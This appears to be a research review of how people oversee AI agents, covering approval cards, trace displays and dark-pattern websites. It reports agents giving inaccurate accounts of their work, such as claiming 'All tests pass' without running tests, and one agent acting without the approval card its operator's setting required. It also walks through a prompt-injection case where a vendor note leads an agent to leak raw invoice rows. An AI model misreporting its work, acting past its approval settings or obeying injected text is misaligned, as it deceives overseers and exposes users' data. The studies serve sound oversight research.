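An engineer who reviews actions by hand can judge only what the prompt shows. Everything on the bookkeeper's card in the invoice job was accurate, but the salaries still went out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that compared four cards with different contents.

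### A harmless request that completes a forbidden job

In their example, an agent has to reconcile a company's supplier invoices, and the user says the outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains injected instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then requests permission to send that file to the auditor.

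The user lets the agent send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The earlier steps also look normal, because an agent that reconciles invoices has to read the raw rows and write a file. Someone can see the breach only by connecting the restriction the user typed at the start, the step that put raw rows into the file, and the file now waiting to go out. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. In a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, the request alone is enough to show the problem.

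A complete log would contain all the evidence, but the reviewer would have to find the relevant lines and work out how they fit together.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

The researchers' alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, is an approval card with a record-keeping system behind it. The card follows four rules:

1. Restate the user's original instruction word for word.
2. Show the exact action, with the tool, file and recipient as the system recorded them, not as the agent describes them. If these details change after the review, the system checks again.
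3. State the combined consequence of the action and the steps that led to it.
4. Link each claim to the recorded events that support it, and show gaps in the evidence as gaps.

The invoice card shows the user's restriction first, with the file's history and the pending email side by side below it. The sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" appears just above the buttons, followed by a second sentence about where the file would go. The card doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

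To write that sentence, the system has to know what each file came from. A recorder that the agent can't alter logs every tool call with its actual inputs and effects. Whenever the agent writes a file, a tracker gives the new file the combined ancestry of everything the agent read to make it. If report.csv draws on files A and B, then

ancestry(report.csv) ⊇ ancestry(A) ∪ ancestry(B).

The tracker may list a source that contributed nothing, but it shouldn't omit a sensitive one without notice. Knowing a file's sources isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a file that really contains only totals also comes from the raw rows. The system therefore checks the user's restriction against both the file's sources and how the agent derived the file from them.

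Before a consequential action, the system returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when its record of the file's origins is incomplete, for example because a tool didn't report what it read. With only two verdicts, it would have to label such an action "allowed", which could hide a leak, or "violation", which would add false alarms without showing the operator that the real problem was a missing record.

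### Four cards, 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each card. After two practice trials, each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The tasks covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps. The last two cards contained identical facts, so comparing them tests only the effect of how the facts were organised.

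| Card | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional: short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 1.3 |
| Exact action: adds tool, file, recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 1.4 |
| Log: adds the instruction and a full history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 1.6 |
| Ledger: same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 1.8 |

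The workload score comes from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which higher scores mean more demanding work. The d′ values, calculated from the two approval rates, rise down the table, so people shown the later cards were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. They were also more inclined to refuse requests in general. If the conventional group had kept its d′ but refused safe requests as often as the ledger group, it would have approved about 43% of the unsafe ones. By that estimate, caution explains about 12 of the 31 percentage points by which approval of unsafe requests fell between the first card and the last.

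Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the conventional card and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger. The log card introduced the user's instruction and the full history together, so it is unclear which of them helped. If the instruction accounts for most of the drop, designers could get much of the benefit by adding one line of text, without doubling the reading time.

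The evidence that the ledger itself helped is weak. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the gap between the last two cards was 7.9 points in the ledger's favour, but the 95% credible interval includes zero, running from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. Reviewers did decide about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the credible interval for that difference narrowly excludes zero.

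The ledger also may not have worked quite as its designers intended. Unsafe approvals fell by about 9 points for cumulative violations, but they also fell by 7.5 points for local ones, which people can recognise without any history. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each card. These groups are small and overlap, but a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

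Plain language alone doesn't solve the problem. Yan's participants, whose cards used everyday words, still approved 40% of the overreaching actions, close to the 43.3% for the exact-action card. For example, 12 of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which wasn't part of the task. People reported a strong sense of control under all three of Yan's permission systems, including the one that blocked the least, so designers can't rely on satisfaction ratings to find a weak card.

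### When the card is wrong

Every consequence statement in the volunteer study was correct. In real use, the tracker would have to produce these statements, and a reviewer who trusts the card may approve a breach that the tracker missed. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people catch a wrong or incomplete summary.

They did test the tracker by itself, on 120 scripted violations and 120 matched harmless actions. It identified 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On the harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 48 when the researchers removed the links between files. When it gave generic warnings about sensitive actions instead of checking them against the user's instruction, it caught only 30, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15.

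The same system can also block actions without involving a person. In tests with two small open-weight models as agents, it blocked every action with a verdict of "violation" or "unknown". Successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other, while each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless jobs. But when some tools stopped reporting what they did, the share of harmless jobs completed fell to 76.7% because so many verdicts were "unknown".

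### One unsafe request in a thousand

Half the requests in the volunteer study were unsafe. An agent at work should make unsafe requests far less often, which changes how useful a card is. The following figures assume that people with the ledger card would still refuse 91 of every 120 unsafe requests and 17 of every 120 safe ones.

| Unsafe requests per 1,000 | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests refused | Safe refusals for each unsafe request stopped |
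|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 379 | 71 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 38 | 135 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 142 | 187 |

If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, reviewers using the ledger card would refuse about 142 safe requests and have a 76% chance of stopping the unsafe one. At the median decision time, reading the 1,000 cards would take them more than nine hours. With the conventional card, they would take half as long, refuse 83 safe requests and have a 45% chance of stopping the unsafe one. Reviewers would therefore stop more unsafe requests with the ledger card, but with either card they would make about 185 mistaken refusals for each correct one.

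That trade-off may be worthwhile before an agent wires money or emails customer records, but it makes no sense for routine file edits. For those, the system could screen requests first and show a card only for the doubtful ones. In its test, the tracker flagged 113 of 120 violations and 7 of 120 harmless actions, counting unknowns as flags. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 59 cards, or half an hour of reading. Reviewers would refuse about 8 safe requests instead of 142 and stop 0.71 unsafe ones instead of 0.76.

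Blocking everything flagged, with no reviewer, would stop 0.94 unsafe requests but also 58 safe ones. The reviewer therefore mainly lets legitimate requests through, and sometimes lets a real breach through as well. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the system block clear violations and leave the unknown cases to people, telling them what evidence is missing. The calculation probably overstates how well reviewers would do, because a safe request that the tracker flags is likely to look suspicious to a person too.

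It also assumes that people behave the same way when threats are rare, and research on visual search suggests they don't. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets fell from half of the trials to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and it has proved hard to reduce. Targets are often even rarer in real screening. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts them well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks.

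People who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. If that happened with the ledger card, reviewers would make fewer than 142 mistaken refusals, but they would also refuse a smaller share of unsafe requests than 0.76. If they kept their d′ of 1.8 but refused only 1% of safe requests, they would stop about 29% of unsafe ones. Searching an X-ray image differs from reading a card, but the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, caught it even less often.

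### Lessons from browser warnings

Software makers had this problem long before agents. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it, presumably because years of accepting such agreements had made it a habit. The habit can form quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which attention to a repeated message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures.

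But most users seem to heed a warning that is usually right. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary browsing. Users continued past only 9% to 23% of the malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which were correct, but past 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings, which often resulted from a badly configured server rather than an attack.

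False alarms aren't the whole explanation, because Firefox users continued past only 33% of the same kind of certificate warning. Firefox remembered a user's exceptions by default, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who heeded the warning on one site and continued past it on another site nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Approval rates, including those for coding agents, call for caution because they depend on how often the software repeats a question the user has already answered.

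The browser data is also relevant to the ledger's fourth rule, which gives reviewers links to the evidence. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the data opened "Technical Details". Links let a careful reviewer check a claim, but a fact that should change the decision has to be on the card itself. Extra confirmation clicks didn't help much either, since 84% of Firefox users who took the first two steps past a certificate warning also took the third.

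### Showing effects instead of commands

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of mishandled files. In 31 of them, the prompt didn't show what a command would do, so a better card could have helped. In the 80 that involved automatic approval, most users never had a card to read. The reports can't be used to estimate how often prompts fail, because people seldom post about a prompt that worked. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, which supports the ledger's rule against relying on the agent's own description.

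A prompt can be complete and still tell the user little. When asked to replace one word in a file, for example, Codex presented a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and searched for the result. The user had to read the code to find out which file would change and how. The option not to be asked again covered every future edit made with the same program.

Sometimes even an expert can't tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for rebuilding a program. Depending on the project's Makefile, it can delete temporary files or the source code. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives an AI reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

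The experiment tested Caper on 102 tasks with hidden damage and 102 harmless twins that used identical requests and commands. Without the report, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With it, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. When the report contained effects predicted by a model instead of observed ones, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The reviewer was a model, so the experiment doesn't measure what people would do with the same report, but no reader could tell two identical commands apart without more information. The method doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to an auditor. For that kind of action, a record of where the file came from is more useful.

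Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners also care whether they can undo an action, which none of the ledger's four rules covers. Whether an action can be undone also affects whether it needs a card. YoloFS, a file system from the group behind the 290-report study, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only when a program tries to reach a protected location, such as a folder of passwords, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, this cut interruptions to 0.4 per task, from 0.9 with ordinary Claude Code, with about the same success rate.

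Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial products in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that they rarely offered such a middle course. Most relied on frequent prompts, and the usual alternative was an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or adjust. In the Claude chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting didn't always produce a card. Claude once created an email draft without showing one because it had inferred permission from the request. An operator who had chosen that setting could reasonably have assumed, seeing no card, that Claude had done nothing.

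With staging, the operator reviews the changes at the end of the job. In 11 tests with hidden damage, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight after YoloFS listed the changed files. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, including one case where a deployment script deleted the source folder. The changes still had to pass the user's final review, but an automated program stood in for the user, so the tests don't show whether a person reading the list would have noticed the damage.

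## Reading the record of an agent's actions: three studies of Magentic-UI

If an agent's changes are held until the end of the job, the operator checks a finished result instead of approving each action. The main evidence for that check is the record of the agent's actions, which can be very long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such a record, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's open-source research interface for an agent that works mainly in a web browser.

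### How Magentic-UI works

The operator types in a task, and the agent proposes a plan as a list of steps in plain English. The operator can edit the steps or ask for changes in the chat. The agent starts only when the operator accepts the plan.

While the agent works, the screen shows the action stream next to a live view of the agent's browser. Each step of the plan has a banner in the stream, with its actions listed below and icons that open the matching screenshots. When the agent completes a step, the banner collapses to a summary. The operator can pause the agent at any time. The operator can also take over by clicking in the browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand control back.

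*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to interrupt people as little as possible, so it shows approval cards only for actions that may be hard to undo. Developers give each type of action one of three labels. Uploading a file is "always irreversible" and needs approval, while scrolling is "never irreversible" and does not. The third label covers actions such as clicking a button, which might have little effect or might place an order, so a separate model decides whether to ask for approval.

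The agent gives a final answer and any files it has made. The operator can check the answer by reopening the steps or asking follow-up questions. Several jobs can run at once, and a red dot marks any that need input.

### Three jobs at once

In the first study, participants ran three jobs at the same time. The researchers chose jobs that the agent sometimes got wrong, and left out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

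| Job | Finished attempts that were wrong | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 | An extra item never reached the cart |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a price it couldn't find |

The one failed pizza order came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

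In the aquarium job, the agent estimated the youth price in six runs. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

These figures count wrong results from a person and an agent working together, so they don't give the rate at which people overlook errors. Some participants saw a problem but couldn't get the agent to fix it, and others didn't mind the problem. One person who received five of the six tuna recipes called that "probably good enough". The scoring was also generous, because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had specified something else.

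The participants found the record repetitive and wordy, and some struggled to catch up when they returned to a job, but they liked the system overall. In Mozannar and colleagues' report on the same sessions, Magentic-UI scored 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and 11 of the 12 participants didn't find it unnecessarily complex. About half of the finished jobs were wrong, so good ratings were a poor guide to errors, as they were with approval cards.

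### Flowchart, citations or specification

To measure error-finding directly, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next gave 12 people, eight of them from the first study, a set of finished jobs and asked whether each answer was correct. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong. Participants used three different displays:

- **Flowchart:** boxes for the agent's main actions, joined by arrows that show their order.
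- **Citations:** a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements that the answer has to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made, such as that a family buying museum membership doesn't want guest passes.

The researchers made these displays by hand and repeated the agent's claims in them, including false ones. Participants could also open the full Magentic-UI record at any time.

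| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Time per job | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s | 2.75 |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s | 2.08 |

Participants preferred the ordinary Magentic-UI record least, giving it an average rank of 3.00. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the record ranked first because it had the most detail.

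The ranking of the displays is tentative. Each display was tested on a different set of three jobs, and the agent got only two in each set wrong, so the flowchart may have had harder jobs. People also spent over two minutes longer per job with the specification than with the other displays. Time alone doesn't explain the differences, though, because people caught more wrong answers with citations than with the flowchart while spending less time.

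Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

An agent can carry out a sensible plan badly, so a sensible process is weak evidence that its answer is right. For the aquarium task, the right method is to look up the annual and daily prices, multiply the daily cost by four and subtract. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent read the youth price on the aquarium's website or made it up. A reader who compares the chart with the steps they would have taken finds a match and accepts the answer. The comparison does catch missing steps, as when one participant noticed that the agent had recommended hikes for families without checking whether the reviewers had children.

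With the specification, the reader instead compares the result with the request, and any requirement the agent didn't meet stays unchecked. One participant said it was the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find. Others felt lost without the sequence of events, and one complained that the context was "very torn apart". Participants opened the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

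### Faster review, but no more errors caught

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the result was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the record to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted the evidence.

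Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new display for four answers and a copy of the ordinary record for the rest. They could also search the web and had about five minutes per answer. The counts in this table were calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary record | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
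| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | | |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

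g = J × (average with new display − average with ordinary record) / standard deviation

J, here 0.97, corrects for small samples. People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new display, and their times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so g is 0.97 × −41/62, or about −0.65. If the times follow a normal curve, an average review with the new display is faster than about 74% of reviews with the ordinary record. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

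The new display saved people time, but they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with it, the same number as with the ordinary record. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people using the ordinary record had rejected by mistake.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. With the new display, they were about equally confident either way, so doubt would no longer help operators decide which jobs to recheck.

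The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. The display showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. One participant said that a tick made the system seem "100% confident". People also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

Some of the errors were omissions, which are hard to find by checking evidence. In one job, the agent named only one of the three members of Apple's board who met the user's criteria. A reader could verify every fact it reported about that person and still not learn about the other two.

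### What 12 people can show

A study with 12 participants is too small to establish how large the effects are, though it can show that a faster, better-liked display doesn't necessarily help people catch more errors. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the new display may improve accuracy by an amount this study couldn't detect. The interval for time also includes zero. Of the paper's nine intervals, only the one for confidence in wrong answers excludes zero, and only just. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people.

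Participants were also free to search the web, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, especially for unimportant tasks, so real reviews probably depend more on the display than these did.

### The full record and the agent's own account

Showing the full record instead of a summary is impractical because there is too much material. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) found that the raw records of 3,973 coding-agent runs averaged 35,664 lines each. Web jobs are shorter, but much of the record is still irrelevant. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web jobs and judged that only 25% of the steps contained evidence for the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

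A summary is readable because it leaves things out, so whoever writes it has to know what matters. This is a problem when the agent summarises its own actions. If it skips half a page of recipes without detecting the omission, it is unlikely to report it.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with software logs of their actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The average report referred to about one action in eleven. Leaving out most actions can be reasonable, since a typical session had 59 and a report on all of them would be as long as the log. Reports covered only a slightly smaller share of actions in sessions where the developer later corrected the agent's code, so low coverage is little use as a warning sign.

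The reports were also least reliable when the agent had changed course. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured the share of a report's sequence of actions that appeared in the same order in the agent's original plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the log. When agents followed their plans, the reports matched the log. The further agents departed from their plans, the more the reports resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. The measure is coarse because it sorts actions into six broad types and a typical report makes only four claims.

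Some reports contained plainly unsupported claims. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run a test. Another reported creating a pull request, but the log contained no such action. Nobody knows how common such claims are. The researchers had a model count them, but drew no conclusion from its figure because it agreed with a human coder only 56% of the time and was too lenient towards the agents.

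These false statements needn't be deliberate. The same model does the work and describes it, so if it treats a failed step as successful, its report will repeat the mistake. The pizza log shows that such mistakes can appear in the action stream as well as the final summary. A reader therefore needs to know which lines the software recorded and which the agent wrote. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 12 professionals who regularly used coding agents questioned agent-written summaries and preferred records of observable actions.

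### Later tests of trace displays

Several later studies found much larger gains from better displays. Among them, *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard with separate views of an agent's activity, timing and files, and Yan and Lei's group tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram.

| Display and study | People | What they had to do | Accuracy, ordinary display and new one | Time, ordinary display and new one |
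|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI, Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Look up facts about a run | 80%, 93% | 145 s, 90 s |
| Graphectory Viewer, Jyu and colleagues | 5 | Find runs with a given pattern | 8%, 84% | Nobody finished in 10 minutes, three people did |
| VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues | 20 | Answer questions about what happened and what went wrong | 76%, 95% | 100 s, 44 s |
| HANSEL, Zhang and colleagues | 14 | Decide whether an answer was right and correct it if not | 75%, 82% | 168 s, 130 s |

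The three studies with clear gains in accuracy mostly tested whether people could find something they had been told to look for. Jyu and colleagues, for example, asked participants to find a run in which the agent had repeated a command at least 20 times, which is far easier to see in a diagram than in text. Everyone in that study also used the text log first, so practice may have improved their results with the diagram. VibeTrace comes closest to testing error-finding, but participants who are asked what caused a failure already know that something failed, unlike an operator reviewing a finished job.

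HANSEL is the closest match to the third Magentic-UI study, and its results are similar. It picks out the web pages that support the agent's answer and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches in place. Someone checking a search for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit could see that the agent had searched in Highland Park, and change the location. People worked faster with HANSEL, but the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases, compared with 17 of 28 when they had the agent's response and ordinary source links. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. That average includes correct answers, so some of the increase may have been justified. But Zhang and colleagues also saw people accept answers after checking only that the agent had taken the expected actions. *Looks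 Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people and found that their confidence stayed flat across tasks even though their detection of defects varied.

### Proposed remedies

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues still favour an overview linked to the detailed record, but they want it to include what the agent didn't do or find, such as sources it never opened and information it looked for but couldn't find. HANSEL already does some of this. When an agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from memory, HANSEL had no supporting pages to display, which made the gap obvious.

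They also suggest that operators write requirements during planning, when they are already thinking about what they want, and that a separate model track those requirements as the agent works. Tracking them accurately is the hard part. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on finding decisions that a user should check. Organising the log into a graph of linked evidence usually helped. But on decisions that real users later objected to, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, with or without the graph.

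A tracker also has to check the evidence itself, or its ticks will repeat the agent's mistakes, as the hand-made ones did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose a simpler safeguard that marks any claimed outcome if the log contains no action that checks it. "All tests pass" would carry a warning if no test had run. This wouldn't catch a badly designed test, but it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or self-knowledge.

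Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing whether prompts that make people think before they accept an answer can counter false confidence. They also want operators to be able to change an assumption and restart from the step it affected. VibeTrace allows this for coding. One user who disliked the look of a finished app went back to just before the agent began building, told it to ask about the design first, and kept the earlier work.

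Only the operator can check some of the agent's assumptions. Neither the log nor any website shows whether the aquarium family lives in Washington State, so the display has to show that assumption prominently, or the agent has to ask. Asking about every such assumption would bring back the constant interruptions that Magentic-UI tries to avoid, so designers also have to decide when the agent should ask.

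## Attention while the agent works: experiments on hidden errors and manipulative websites

Operators who stay with an agent while it works can test each result as it appears and step in before a mistake spreads, so they ought to do better than someone who only reviews the finished job. Researchers have tested this with programmers working alongside a coding agent and with people watching an agent use websites designed to trick it.

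### Errors that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew some Python each used an agent to build six small features, such as a billing total or a class waiting list. The agent wrote the code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each feature had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it over, and the researchers warned them that the check covered only basic functions.

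The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect, which made the check fail and displayed a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect but still passed the check. For example, the billing code was supposed to subtract refunds but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

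Participants readily noticed the blatant defects, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). The rate varied widely by bug, from 9 of 12 in the billing task to 1 of 12 in a task where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. A different set of bugs would therefore have given a different average. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the feature met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

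The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, the 23 intermediate ones 39% and the six beginners 17%, but the less skilled programmers weren't correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating work doesn't seem to teach people how to check it.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at that point in a program. Participants judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

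The 39% figure could be too high or too low for everyday work. The 36 participants had more reason than usual to be suspicious, since the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, but one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

### Activity is poor proof of supervision

*Looks Fine to Me* separates three things that the word "oversight" can mean:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, measured by their own ratings.
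- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did to check, such as rereading the requirements, running the code or questioning the agent.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

The researchers tracked how far people got with each silent defect. Participants did three tasks, saw how their features had performed, and then did three more.

| Progress on silent defects | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
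|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it (including one per round by another route) | 10 | 18 |

People did extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, which an activity log would have shown, but they fixed fewer than half of the defects. Many checks were generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five tasks, people ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the output meant. Success nearly doubled in the second round, although the number of people doing extra checks hardly changed. They chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better, perhaps because of the feedback, the extra practice or both.

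Time looks like a better measure. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which might mean they were reading or thinking. But people who find a defect then have to fix it, so some of the extra time went to the fix. Requiring reviewers to keep each job open for ten minutes would make reviews longer but wouldn't necessarily help them catch more defects.

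Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Across the group, people's gaze settled on new points less often when they caught a defect, but the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern. The watch data didn't distinguish successes from failures either, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. On this evidence, gaze and pulse data can't reliably show an interface whether someone is supervising well.

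People's ratings of their own thoroughness were slightly more useful than their confidence. The same 16 people rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, in the task where they caught the defect. But a rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so an organisation couldn't use the ratings to rank its reviewers.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

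A dark pattern is a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked consent box. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites modelled on shops, social networks and video services, each with a different dark pattern.

In the first phase, six agents used the sites alone. They often avoided a trick without recognising it, for instance by choosing the first item with a reasonable price. Recognising a trick didn't always help, because the agents prioritised finishing the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noticed that a data-sharing box was already ticked and left it ticked. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the dark patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five. Newer models have replaced these agents, so the study is now mainly of interest for how people supervised them.

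The second phase had 22 participants, who didn't know the study was about dark patterns. Each did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. They could pause the recording, let it run to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

People working alone mostly failed because they rushed or acted out of habit. Some skimmed the terms for anything that "jumps out". Others created an account they didn't need because so many websites require one. But when a shop slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% noticed and corrected it, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item and checked out anyway.

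The table shows the five dark patterns that had made Operator stop and ask, followed by an average for the rest. Each figure for a single pattern is based on about 11 people.

| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected by default | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
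| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

Avoidance rates were higher with oversight for ten patterns, equal for four and lower for two. (The paper's count of 14 improvements appears to include the ties.) Operator could handle the 11 patterns in the last row by itself, so the supervisor had little to add. The other five are a better test of the supervisor, and for those the average avoidance rate rose from 33% for people working alone to 54% for people working with Operator.

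Much of the improvement came from people ending a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They could avoid a dark pattern this way without noticing it. Every website contained one, so stopping always counted in the participant's favour. The experiment therefore could not measure how often the same caution would make people abandon harmless tasks on honest websites.

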